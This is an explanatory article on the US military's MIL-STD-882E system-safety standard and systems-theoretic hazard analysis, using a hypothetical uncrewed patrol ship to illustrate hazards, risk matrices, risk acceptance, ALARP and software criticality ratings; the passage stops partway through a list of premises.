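# System-safety standards and systems-theoretic hazard analysis for autonomous military systems

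## What system safety means for a military system

System safety is a branch of engineering that looks for conditions in which a system could accidentally cause death, injury or destruction. Practitioners remove those conditions where they can, reduce the risk of the rest, and submit the remaining risk to an official, who may accept or refuse it. The central document for the United States military is MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (Department of Defense, 2012), which government buyers write into contracts for ships, aircraft, weapons and software. It covers a system from first design to disposal and counts the people who run the system as part of it.

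Much of system safety developed to deal with parts that fail. But software that steers a vessel or selects a target can cause an accident even when every part works, and a newer method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts from that possibility.

### A collision in which nothing breaks

In a hypothetical case, an uncrewed patrol ship crosses a fishing ground at night in a moderate sea. Its radar picks up echoes from the waves, known as sea clutter. The ship's navigation software removes clutter by discarding any echo that is weak and does not persist from one sweep of the antenna to the next. A wooden boat with two people aboard sits low in the water ahead. Its echo is faint, and the swell hides the boat on every second or third sweep. The software classes the boat as clutter and holds the ship's course, and the ship runs the boat down.

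An investigator who took the ship apart after the accident would find no faulty parts. The radar met its specification, the processor ran without error, and the rudder would have responded to any command. The filter also worked as designed, but its designers had assumed that any weak, intermittent radar return came from water.

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its specified function for a stated time under stated conditions. The Department of Defense defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness, damage or environmental harm. The ship did perfectly by the first measure but was unsafe by the second from the moment it entered the fishing ground. An unreliable ship can also be safe, since one whose engine will not start endangers nobody while tied to its pier.

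The distinction matters because the usual remedies for unreliability would not protect the people in the boat. A second, identical navigation computer would apply the same filter to the same echoes and also discard the boat's echo. A looser filter would keep it, but would also keep echoes from many wave crests, and the ship would then swerve to avoid waves. Someone has to settle this trade-off at the design stage, and counting component failures will not determine the right choice.

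Leveson's *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World* describes an accident of this kind on a Navy flight. In a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. Nobody involved knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. Leveson, an engineer at MIT who devised STPA, calls such events component interaction accidents and distinguishes them from component failure accidents. Her other main example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs produced false touchdown signals as they unfolded, and the software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The software requirements had omitted this sensor noise.

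*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a closer parallel to the patrol ship, in which a driverless taxi followed a long articulated bus and ran into the back of it. The taxi's sensors had detected the rear half of the bus, but its tracking system had discarded that detection in favour of the front half.

### Mishap, hazard, risk and assurance

MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap as an event or series of events that causes unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, damage to equipment or property, or damage to the environment. In the invented case, the mishap is the collision and the two deaths.

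Because a mishap must involve "unintentional" harm, a warship that sinks an enemy boat on orders has not had one. The previous revision, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), defined a mishap as an "unplanned event", whereas the 2012 text applies the qualifier to the harm. A deliberate missile launch that unintentionally kills bystanders fits the 2012 definition better, since the launch itself was planned. However, the 2012 definition of a hazard still refers to an unplanned event.

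A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) gives the example that fuel in an undesired location is a hazard, but fuel itself is not. By the same reasoning, the hazard is a ship bearing down on a boat that is missing from the ship's picture of the sea, not the clutter filter itself. The filter's rule is what the standard calls a causal factor, a mechanism that triggers the hazard.

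STPA defines a hazard more narrowly, as a system state that leads to a loss in worst-case surroundings. For the patrol ship, that state might be "too close to another vessel to stop or turn away in time". In the worst case, the other vessel is a fishing boat whose crew is asleep or whose engine is dead, and the two collide. An analyst using the broad definition could also list heavy swell or unlit boats as hazards, whereas STPA limits the list to states that the designers and operators have some way to prevent.

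Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. In the collision case, severity is fixed at the top of the scale because somebody could die, but probability depends on where the ship goes. On a closed test range with no small craft, the same ship with the same filter has almost no chance of killing anyone, although the flaw remains. In a fishing ground, it might meet a dozen wooden boats a night. Risk is a judgement about the hazard in a particular use, so it can change even when the ship does not. The hazard itself is a condition, so an engineer can design it out.

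The standard sets a lower goal than its own definition of safety because no ship is free of every condition that can cause death. It defines system safety as achieving *acceptable* risk within the limits of operational effectiveness, time and cost. Acceptable risk is whatever risk the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The definition therefore depends on a person's decision, and the quality of that decision depends on which hazards the analysts identified beforehand, since an official cannot knowingly accept the risk of a hazard that nobody recorded.

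Assurance is justified confidence, based on analysis, test and review, that a system is safe enough for its stated use. The standard's 2012 list of definitions has no entry for it. The closest concept is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Koopman and Widen trace it to the British defence standard Def Stan 00-56. The environment is the condition people tend to overlook. A thousand hours of trials in open water would give good grounds for confidence in the patrol ship there, but little evidence of how it would perform around wooden boats in a swell.

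The civilian car industry shows why a standard's definition of a hazard matters. In ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic faults in road vehicles, a hazard is a potential source of harm caused by *malfunctioning* behaviour. Koopman and Widen point out that this implicitly assumes a system that perfectly carries out its design intent will be safe. The patrol ship would count as safe under that assumption. The industry addressed the problem with a companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers gaps in the specification and limits of the sensors. MIL-STD-882E never had this problem, because its definition of a hazard does not depend on a malfunction. Whether the analysts on a given program find hazards of this kind depends on the methods they use.

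### Two methods that start from failure

Fault tree analysis works backwards from an unwanted event. The analyst puts the event at the top of a diagram, asks what could directly bring it about, and repeats the question for each answer until reaching basic events with known or estimated probabilities. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone, and an AND gate joins causes that must coincide. If the basic events are independent, the analyst multiplies probabilities at an AND gate and, when they are small, adds them at an OR gate. With invented figures for one voyage:

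In this example, a ship hits a boat if its steering jams, or if its radar and camera both fail. The steering has a 1 in 100,000 chance of jamming, the radar has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the camera has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If these failures are independent, the probability of a collision is about 0.00001 + (0.001 × 0.01) = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000.

Failure modes and effects analysis runs the other way, from the parts upwards. The analyst lists each component, the ways in which it can fail, and the effect of each failure on the components around it and on the whole system. A version with the initials FMECA adds a ranking by criticality. Two rows for the ship might read:

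The ship cannot turn if the rudder actuator jams at its present angle, and it may collide with something. If the radar receiver loses sensitivity, the ship detects boats late and has less room to turn.

Neither example covers the accident, because none of the basic events in the tree occurs on the night of the collision and no row of the table applies. Leveson argues that this limitation is inherent, since both methods assume that component failures cause accidents. That is a little too strong for fault trees, because an analyst can add a box labelled "filter rejects a real boat". But nothing in the method prompts the analyst to think of that event. The analyst must also give it a probability, which depends on the boats and the weather and cannot be estimated from a bench test of the computer. Both methods remain good at analysing component failures, such as a jammed rudder, which is what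 engineers designed them for.

### Remote, supervised and independent operation

A military system is autonomous in a given function when its software, once a person has started it, chooses and carries out an action without a person deciding on that action. The definition is specific to a function because one ship may steer itself and still need a human order to fire. Engineers applying MIL-STD-882E likewise assign a software control category, a rating of how much control the software has, to each software function and not to the vessel as a whole.

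Under remote operation, the vessel has no crew, but a person elsewhere makes the decisions and sends each helm and engine order over a radio link. This would not necessarily have saved the fishermen. If the clutter filter sits between the radar and the operator's screen, the fishermen would be missing from the screen just as they were missing from the software's data.

Under human supervision, the software chooses the course while a person watches and can override it. This protects the boat only if the display shows the discarded echo, the supervisor recognises it, and there is time left to act. At 20 knots a ship covers about 10 metres a second, so a boat that becomes visible at 600 metres leaves one minute for all of this. Koopman and Widen cite a discouraging example from the road, a US investigation into cars with driving automation that kept hitting emergency vehicles, with at least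 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. The common theme in the eventual recall was that the cars did too little to keep drivers attentive or to keep the automation within the conditions that suited it, rather than any single reproducible defect.

A system acts independently when nobody can intervene in time, either by design or because the radio link has dropped. A supervised ship that loses its link becomes independent with no change to its software, so analysts have to examine it in both states.

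Removing the person also removes work that nobody had listed as a safety function. A pilot, for instance, is supposed to avoid extreme weather, which keeps the aircraft within the conditions it was designed for. Koopman and Widen argue that an autonomous system must do this for itself, by not starting outside those conditions and by responding safely if it leaves them. Stopping is not always the safe response. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of driverless taxis interfering with their work, a figure that later rose to 74, and often the car had stopped to avoid a crash. No report definitively tied these incidents to an injury, but the delays were themselves a risk. A patrol ship that stops in a shipping lane poses a similar problem.

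According to the Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering* page, the discipline needs further development because of the growth of autonomy, artificial intelligence and software. The department also has a handbook for uncrewed vehicles, the *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition*, for use alongside the standard.

### From 1969 to the 2023 change

*Evolution of MIL-STD-882E* (McAllister and Turner) traces military system safety to a 1962 Air Force document on ballistic missiles. Before then, engineers did their safety analyses after the fact. A specification for aircraft, space and electronic systems followed in 1966, and the first MIL-STD-882 in 1969. That first issue made a system safety program mandatory for everything the Department of Defense bought, according to *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (Smith, 2008).

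| Issue | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882 | 15 July 1969 | First department-wide standard |
| Revision A | 28 June 1977 | Added hazard probability and the idea of accepting risk |
| Revision B | 30 March 1984 | First detailed treatment of software |
| Revision C | 19 January 1993 | Merged hardware and software safety work |
| Revision D | 10 February 2000 | Cut the task descriptions; told programs what to achieve, not how |
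| Revision E | 11 May 2012 | Restored the tasks; added software safety techniques |
| Revision E, Change 1 | 27 September 2023 | Added civilian harm |

Revision D came out of a drive to simplify military purchasing, and its users soon thought it had too little detail. "We overdid it," wrote McAllister and Turner, an Air Force official and a Raytheon engineer. They expected the replacement by the winter of 2005, but it didn't appear until 2012.

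The department's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm led to Change 1, as Hales (2023) explains in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*. The plan called for safety reviews of future weapons to cover features such as an abort after launch. Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm and included requirements for limiting it among those a program should identify. Hales lists no changes to the definitions of mishap, hazard or risk, so the 2012 wording stands.

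Revision F has been under discussion for some years. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Air Force would draft revision F if the Department of Defense's standardization council approved. The revision does not seem to have appeared, since a U.S. Air Force safety supplement of May 2026 still cites revision E with Change 1. The department now also calls itself the Department of War and has begun to reissue older instructions under that name, but revision E and Change 1 carry the old name.

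STPA came well after the standard had taken shape, and one of its first uses on a real defence system was in 2005, on the US ballistic missile defence network. It is based on STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which Leveson treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. An analyst using STPA asks which commands could be dangerous in which circumstances, and then why a person or a computer might give them. An obvious example for the patrol ship is "hold course" when a boat is ahead. MIL-STD-882E allows STPA because its basic requirement for identifying hazards calls for a systematic analysis without naming a particular technique.

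## How MIL-STD-882E finds hazards, rates risk and decides who may accept it

The Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E sets out a process with eight elements. In order, a program documents its approach, identifies hazards, assesses their risk, lists possible mitigations, carries some of them out, checks that they work, obtains an official's acceptance of the remaining risk, and manages that risk until the system's disposal. Programs sometimes have to return to an earlier step, for example when a test exposes a hazard that nobody had listed.

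### What binds when a contract names no task

If a buyer puts the standard into a contract in a single line, only Sections 3 and 4 are mandatory. Section 3 contains the definitions, and Section 4 contains the eight elements and some rules for software. According to Hales, Change 1 reworded the opening of Section 4 into contractually binding language.

The rest of the standard is optional. It describes 25 tasks in management, analysis, evaluation and verification, and a contractor must perform only those that the contract names. Naming one task does not make any other mandatory. The appendices, which contain the only full set of probability figures, are guidance.

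A contractor who meets only the minimum requirements therefore does not have to perform any particular analysis. This matters for a system like the hypothetical patrol ship that ran down a fishing boat, because the ship's safety depends partly on its links with other vessels and a control station ashore. Task 209, the system-of-systems hazard analysis, covers such links. A buyer who leaves Task 209 out of the contract has to trust the contractor to cover those links under the general duty to identify hazards.

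### The plan and the hazard list

In the first element, the program manager (the government official in charge) and the contractor write a plan describing how safety work fits into the rest of the engineering. They list the safety requirements that apply to the system, such as noise limits, rules on how munitions react to accidental heat or impact and, since 2023, requirements for limiting civilian harm. They pass the relevant requirements down to subcontractors. They also set out how officials will accept risk.

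The plan must include a hazard tracking system, which is the program's permanent record. For each hazard, it includes at least the possible mishap, the risk assessments, the mitigations identified and selected, the evidence that the selected mitigations work, and every acceptance of risk. The contractor and the government both have access, and the government keeps broad rights to the data.

In the second element, analysts identify hazards and enter them in that record. They have to cover hardware, software, the interfaces between people and machines, the intended use and the operating environment. They draw on past mishaps, health data, users' skills and physical characteristics, and experience with similar systems. The search covers the system's whole life and includes dangers to the public.

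In principle, this list is broad enough to cover the problem with the patrol ship's radar filter, since wooden boats in a swell are part of the operating environment. But it only gives subjects to consider, and an analyst could consider the environment without thinking of a wooden boat in a swell.

### Severity, probability and the matrix

In the third element, analysts assign each hazard a severity category and a probability level for every mode of the system, including operation, maintenance, testing and storage.

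| Severity category | People | Environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to under $1 million |
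| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness that costs no work days | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

Any one of these outcomes is enough to put a hazard in the category, so the loss of a $12 million boat with no one aboard gets the same severity rating as one death or fifty. The monetary figure includes repairs, replacement, cleanup, the cost of injuries and any expected fines.

| Probability level | One item | Whole fleet | Example figures |
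|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Likely to happen often in its life | Happens continuously | 1 in 10 or more |
| Probable (B) | Will happen several times in its life | Will happen frequently | From 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 |
| Occasional (C) | Likely to happen sometime in its life | Will happen several times | From 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 |
| Remote (D) | Unlikely but possible in its life | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | From 1 in 1,000,000 to under 1 in 1,000 |
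| Improbable (E) | So unlikely that analysts can assume it will not happen | Unlikely but possible | Under 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Eliminated (F) | Cannot happen | Cannot happen | None |

The figures come from the optional Appendix A. The binding text contains only one number, in a remark that Improbable generally means less than one in a million. Under that text, representative data on how often a mishap occurs are preferable, but analysts may use the verbal descriptions where no such data exist.

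The severity number and the probability letter together form a risk assessment code, such as 1A for a catastrophic mishap that happens frequently. The risk assessment matrix converts the code into one of four risk levels.

| | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) | Eliminated (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic (1)** | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
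| **Critical (2)** | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| **Marginal (3)** | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| **Negligible (4)** | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

Only hazards of negligible severity can be rated Low, so a hazard that could kill somebody stays at Medium or above until it is eliminated. Programs must use these tables unless their military department formally approves an alternative derived from them. Hales lists no changes to the tables in Change 1. Software gets a separate rating because it has no failure history for estimating a probability. Critics dispute whether the matrix ranks even hardware risks reliably.

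A simple hardware hazard shows how the scoring works. Suppose that a rubber fuel hose runs above a hot exhaust in the patrol ship's engine compartment. If the hose splits, diesel sprays onto the exhaust and ignites. The ship has no crew at sea, but mechanics run the engine in port and could be in the compartment at the time. Records from similar boats suggest one fatal fire for every 200 years of service by a single ship. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

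The severity is Catastrophic because a mechanic could die. The probability is 1 in 200, or 0.005, for each year of a ship's service, which falls within the example range for Occasional. The code is 1C and the risk is High.

This result depends heavily on the unit of exposure. If the ship makes 50 voyages a year, its chance of a fatal fire is 1 in 10,000 per voyage, which counts as Remote, and the risk drops to Serious even though the hose is the same. Appendix A allows many units, including flight hours, missile firings, miles driven and the life of one item. The standard therefore requires a program to document its numerical definitions, and anyone who reads a risk code needs to check them.

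This first assessment gives the initial risk, which stays in the record as a fixed baseline. The program also records a target risk, the level the manager plans to reach, and an event risk for each test, demonstration or fielding.

### Mitigations in order of preference

The fourth element produces a list of possible mitigations, with an estimate of how far each would reduce the risk. The goal is to eliminate the hazard. If that is impossible, the program should reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level within the constraints of cost, schedule and performance. Engineers consider five kinds of measure in decreasing order of effectiveness:

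1. **Eliminate the hazard by choosing another design or material.** An electric motor would leave no diesel to burn, although its batteries could bring a fire hazard of their own.
2. **Alter the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe.** A double-walled steel pipe would catch a leak from the inner pipe before it reached the exhaust.
3. **Add engineered features or devices.** A sensor between the two walls could close a valve and cut off the fuel.
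4. **Provide warning devices.** An alarm could tell the mechanics to leave.
5. **Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.** The yard could forbid anyone to enter the compartment while the engine is running.

The measures at the top of the list work whether or not anybody is paying attention. An alarm works only if someone hears it and reacts in time, and a rule works only if people follow it. The standard therefore recommends against relying on the fifth kind of measure alone for a Catastrophic or Critical hazard. This is advice, since the text uses "should" and not "shall". However, the standard never allows training, warnings or protective equipment to move a hazard to Eliminated. The bottom two kinds of measure are even weaker on an uncrewed ship because nobody is aboard. For example, an alarm in the engine compartment alerts nobody unless it also sounds ashore.

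In the fifth element, the program selects measures based on their cost, feasibility and effectiveness, and implements them. Engineers present the current hazards and their scores at technical reviews. In the sixth element, the program uses analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection to show that each measure is in place and works.

If the steel pipe reduces the chance of a fatal fire to 1 in 10,000 a year, and the cut-off valve then fails to stop one leak in 200, multiplying the two probabilities gives 1 in 2 million a year.

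| Design | Chance of a fatal fire per ship each year | Code | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber hose | 1 in 200 | 1C | High |
| Double-walled steel pipe | 1 in 10,000 | 1D | Serious |
| Steel pipe with cut-off valve | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1E | Medium |

The severity stays the same because a fire could still kill a mechanic. The Remote band is also very wide. A cheaper pipe that only brought the chance down to 1 in 1,100 would get the same code as the steel one, though the mechanics would be in about nine times as much danger.

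### Who accepts the remaining risk

The seventh element produces a signed decision. The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (DoD Instruction 5000.88, 2020) assigns that decision to more senior officials for higher risks.

| Risk level | Who accepts it | Must the user representative formally agree? |
|---|---|---|
| High | Component acquisition executive, or the Defense Acquisition Executive | Yes |
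| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer | Yes |
| Medium | Program manager | No |
| Low | Program manager | No |

A component acquisition executive heads buying for a military department or defence agency, and the Defense Acquisition Executive does the same for the whole Department of Defense. A program executive officer oversees a group of related programs. When several services share a program, the lead service provides the acceptance authorities. In the fuel hose example, the acquisition executive would decide whether to accept the risk of the original design, the program executive officer would decide for the steel pipe, and the program manager would decide once the cut-off valve had been shown to work.

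The program manager therefore decides whether to accept the risk in 11 of the matrix's 20 combinations of severity and probability, excluding eliminated hazards. These 11 include every fatal hazard rated Improbable. The manager is also responsible for the program's cost and schedule. A team under pressure has a reason to prefer a score of 1E to 1D, because the lower score keeps the decision inside the program and removes the need for the user's formal agreement. Reviewers should look hardest at scores just below the level that would require a higher authority's acceptance.

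When a system enters service, the user representative is the command or agency formally chosen to represent its users. For a test, it is the command responsible for the people, equipment and surroundings exposed to the risk. The representative takes part throughout the system's life and must formally agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. The representative must also be of equivalent rank to the acceptance authority, which makes it harder for a senior acquisition official to pressure a junior officer into agreeing. For lesser risks, the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020) requires the manager to consult the representative on which ones to eliminate, reduce or accept.

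The program may not expose people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard until an official has accepted the risk. This lets the official refuse, delay the test or pay for another safeguard before the mechanics enter the compartment. The rule covers trials as well as service, so one system may need many acceptances.

The department seems to regard this rule as essential. When a working group looked for a commercial standard to replace MIL-STD-882E, it identified 31 candidates and found only one, GEIA-STD-0010, viable enough to evaluate in full. According to Hales, the group rejected it in 2022. Among other faults, GEIA-STD-0010 did not require a risk matrix or approval before exposure.

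A 2012 briefing published by the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, adds two limits on risk acceptance. Officials should accept a risk at its actual level on the day the system enters service, not at the level that planned improvements might later achieve. A ship that sails before anyone has verified its cut-off valve carries a Serious risk, even if its target level is lower. Each acceptance is also valid only for a particular configuration, use and environment.

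### The rules in 2026

The 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E refers readers to DoD Instruction 5000.02 for the acceptance authorities, but the department has since divided that instruction among several new ones and moved its engineering rules to 5000.88. Change 1 to the standard refers instead to the 5000 series. The Department of War's official list of instructions, *DoW Issuances*, showed no amendments to 5000.88 in September 2026, although the department had changed 5000.02 in April. The assignments in the table above therefore still apply.

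Some of the job titles and procedures behind the risk-acceptance rules have changed. In July 2026 the U.S. Air Force (2026) redesignated its program executive officers as portfolio acquisition executives. DoD Instruction 5000.88 doesn't mention the new title, but it assigns Serious risks to an official at program executive officer level, so the holder of the new post presumably inherits them. The definition of the user representative relies on a process for setting military requirements that the department replaced in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. A program that starts now would do well to name both the official who accepts Serious risks and the user representative in its safety plan.

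The reorganization could also affect which risks officials accept. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives the new executives authority to move money and adjust a system's features to deliver on time and under budget. An executive with that authority can pay for a cut-off valve instead of accepting the risk of going without one. But the incentives favour speed. GovWin IQ's *Defense Acquisition Transformation Efforts Target Supporting Systems and Processes* describes a memo that requires officials to justify every review by its contribution to faster fielding. Safety reviews will often fail that test even when they are worth the delay.

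### Weapon safety review boards

Weapons also go through a specialist review. Each service runs its own, such as the one by the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board. A joint process applies when two or more services or agencies intend to use the same weapon. Its manual, the Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014), covers weapons, ammunition and anything else that contains explosives or similar energetic materials. A 2023 instruction on the joint reviews also covers lasers.

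AcqNotes' *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Process*, an unofficial guide, lists the occasions for a joint review, including an urgent request from several services, a change that could affect the safety of a joint weapon, and a request from the program manager. The joint review takes place together with the services' own reviews rather than adding another round, so a program should not have to defend the same weapon to each service in turn.

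The boards work mainly from a safety data package, a file of evidence about the weapon that the program prepares according to the *DoD Safety Data Package Preparation Guide*. Their main contribution is an independent review by weapon specialists, who can question the program's hazard scores and look for missing hazards before the list reaches an acceptance authority. Under 5000.88, the three levels of official still decide whether to accept the risk. The joint process does not cover every dangerous system. For example, an unarmed patrol ship would fall outside it even if the ship could collide with fishing boats.

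### After the system enters service

The eighth element requires the program office to keep the hazard record up to date until the system's disposal. The office watches for changes in hardware, software, users, missions and connections to other systems, and for news of mishaps. If it finds a new hazard, or learns that a known one is worse than it thought, an official has to accept the new risk. The office also helps investigate the most serious mishaps by analysing the hazards that contributed to them.

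Moving the patrol ship from a closed test range to a fishing ground should trigger a new assessment, as should a software update that changes the radar filter. Both assessments depend on someone telling the safety staff about the change, and the standard requires procedures to make sure this happens.

### "Acceptable" and "as low as reasonably practicable"

The American definition of acceptable risk depends on an official's willingness to bear it, but British law uses a different test. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts had already interpreted similar words in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) to mean that an employer can leave out a safety measure only if its cost, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Engineers call a risk that passes this test ALARP,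 for "as low as reasonably practicable".

British defence policy requires risks to life to be both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Defence Standard 00-056 sets the matching requirements for contractors, who must supply a safety case.

The two rules can lead to different decisions about the same ship. Suppose a British patrol ship has the double-walled pipe but no cut-off valve, and will serve for 25 years. Its chance of a fatal fire is 1 in 10,000 a year, which comes to 0.0025 expected deaths over its life. If officials value preventing one death at £2 million, removing the risk is worth about £5,000. A valve that costs £7,500 would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. The ALARP rule would still require it, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. The rule would not require an electric motor for an extra £500,000, which is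 100 times the benefit.

An American program executive officer could accept the ship without the valve if the user representative agreed. MIL-STD-882E pushes programs to reduce risk further through its order of precedence and its goal of the "lowest acceptable level". But it treats cost and schedule as constraints and does not specify how much weight to give them against safety, so two officials could accept quite different risks from identical ships and both meet the definition.

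The case for the American rule is that it makes a particular person responsible. A named official of suitable rank must sign for the risk, and a representative of the people exposed must agree to the larger risks. The official can also consider the danger of *not* having the equipment, such as when troops need it at once, without having to present the choice as a safety calculation. The common matrix lets senior officials compare very different programs, which is difficult with long written arguments.

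The argument for the British rule is that willingness to accept a risk is a poor test of whether anyone should bear it. An official who has seen only one design may not know that £7,500 would make it much safer. Under the ALARP rule, whoever wants to leave the valve out must justify doing so. The rule also applies below any threshold, so a team cannot stop reducing a risk simply because it has fallen to Medium. The safety case also explicitly states the conditions under which its argument holds. For the patrol ship, someone would have to defend the claim that the radar can detect the boats in the ship's operating area.

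A safety case, the written argument that a system is safe, can still be flawed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air duct. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it was full of errors. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for 30 years.

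The British rule is better for deciding when to stop reducing a risk, because it requires a comparison with the measures that a program has turned down. An American program could make the same comparison without a new standard. Its hazard tracking system must already list both the mitigations that engineers identified and the ones they selected. The minimum contents do not include reasons for rejecting the others, but a contract could require them, and the official would then see, before signing, what a safer ship would have cost.

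## How the standard treats software that acts on its own

The probability assigned to the patrol ship's fuel hose came from records of fires on similar boats, but no such records exist for its navigation software. In MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine and rules out basing it on historical data. Hoses of one type wear out at similar rates, so an engineer can learn about a new hose from old ones, but software does not wear out. The clutter filter treats the same echoes the same way every time, so the chance of a collision depends on how often the ship meets a boat that the filter gets wrong. Developers also write most military software for a single application, so engineers have few comparable programs to learn from.

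The standard rates software by how much control it has over a hazardous function, and combines that rating with the severity of the possible mishap. Engineers can usually work out from an early design who or what could stop the software, long before anyone has written the code.

### Five degrees of control

The software control categories run from 1, for the most control, to 5, for no effect on safety. The examples below are invented.

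| Category | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware with no planned, safe way for anyone or anything else to step in | A ship's defensive gun that fires at an incoming missile before anyone could stop it |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to act, or displays a warning that an operator must act on at once | A drone's autopilot that a separate ground-avoidance system can override |
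| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies critical information, with several independent safeguards for each hazard | Launch software that needs an officer to close a separate firing switch, with independent interlocks behind it |
| 4. Influential | Supplies safety-related information for decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | A program that charts engine temperatures for mechanics |
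| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and supplies no safety information | A program that orders uniforms |

The standard uses "autonomous" more narrowly than the military ordinarily does. A ship that steers itself belongs in category 1 only if no safeguard can reliably catch its mistakes. The safeguard has to be part of the design, so a sailor who might happen to notice a mistake does not count. Software can also serve as the safeguard. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which updated a 2007 guide, defines a "control entity" as a person or software with authority to command the system.

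### The criticality index and the work it demands

The category and the severity together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

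The index in this table sets the level of rigor, which is the amount of analysis and testing that the software must receive. The table looks like the risk assessment matrix but does not measure risk. Software with an index of 1 needs a lot of scrutiny but may still turn out to be very good.

| Index | Required work | Risk level if the work is missing or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
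| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed the rating | None |

The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) breaks these broad headings into individual tasks and names who should do each one. Developers run unit tests and trace safety requirements to hazards at indices 1 to 4. They review the requirements for correctness and completeness at indices 1 to 3. Detailed walkthroughs of safety-critical code are required only at index 1.

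The guide also sets targets for structural coverage, a measure of how much of a program the tests have exercised. At index 3, the tests must run every statement at least once. Index 2 adds condition/decision coverage, which requires every condition, and every decision built from those conditions, to come out true at least once and false at least once. Index 1 adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the decision by itself.

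### Navigation software that can kill

An analyst can assess the function that sets the patrol ship's course by following the steps in a briefing from the National Defense Industrial Association. The analyst starts with a hazard, rates the software's control over it, looks up the index, and reviews the results of the required tasks.

The hazard is a ship heading toward a boat it has not detected. A collision could kill someone, so the severity is Catastrophic. The category depends on what could stop the ship. If the radio link is down, nobody ashore can stop it, and the function belongs in category 1. A supervisor with a working link is not an independent safeguard if the supervisor's display depends on the same clutter filter, so that supervision does not justify category 2. An infrared camera with its own computer and connection to the engine controls would make a better case for category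 2.

The index is 1 in either category, so the camera makes the ship safer but does not reduce the program's software work. The index would be 2 only if a person or another system had to complete each steering command, with redundant safeguards behind it. The ship would then no longer steer itself in the way its buyers probably wanted.

If the money runs out before anyone has analysed the code, the program must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The program manager must then document a decision either to pay for the analysis or to prepare a formal risk assessment for the acquisition executive. This gives managers a good reason to finish the analysis, since skipping it means explaining themselves to someone far more senior.

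If the program does finish, it uses the results to reassess the risk. The standard's optional Appendix B rates a defect that could contribute to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap by counting the independent interlocks or human actions that could still prevent it. The risk is High with none left, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. A defect that hides boats from the navigation software would therefore be High on the original ship and Serious on a ship with the separate camera. But somebody first has to recognise the filter's rule as a defect, even though the filter does exactly what its specification requires.

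### Does rigor make software safe?

The argument for relying on rigor has four premises:

1. Software does not wear out, so its dangerous behaviour comes from mistakes that people made when they specified, designed or wrote it.
2. Analysis and testing find such mistakes, and more analysis and testing find more of them.
3. After enough of this work, the software will very probably do what its specification requires.
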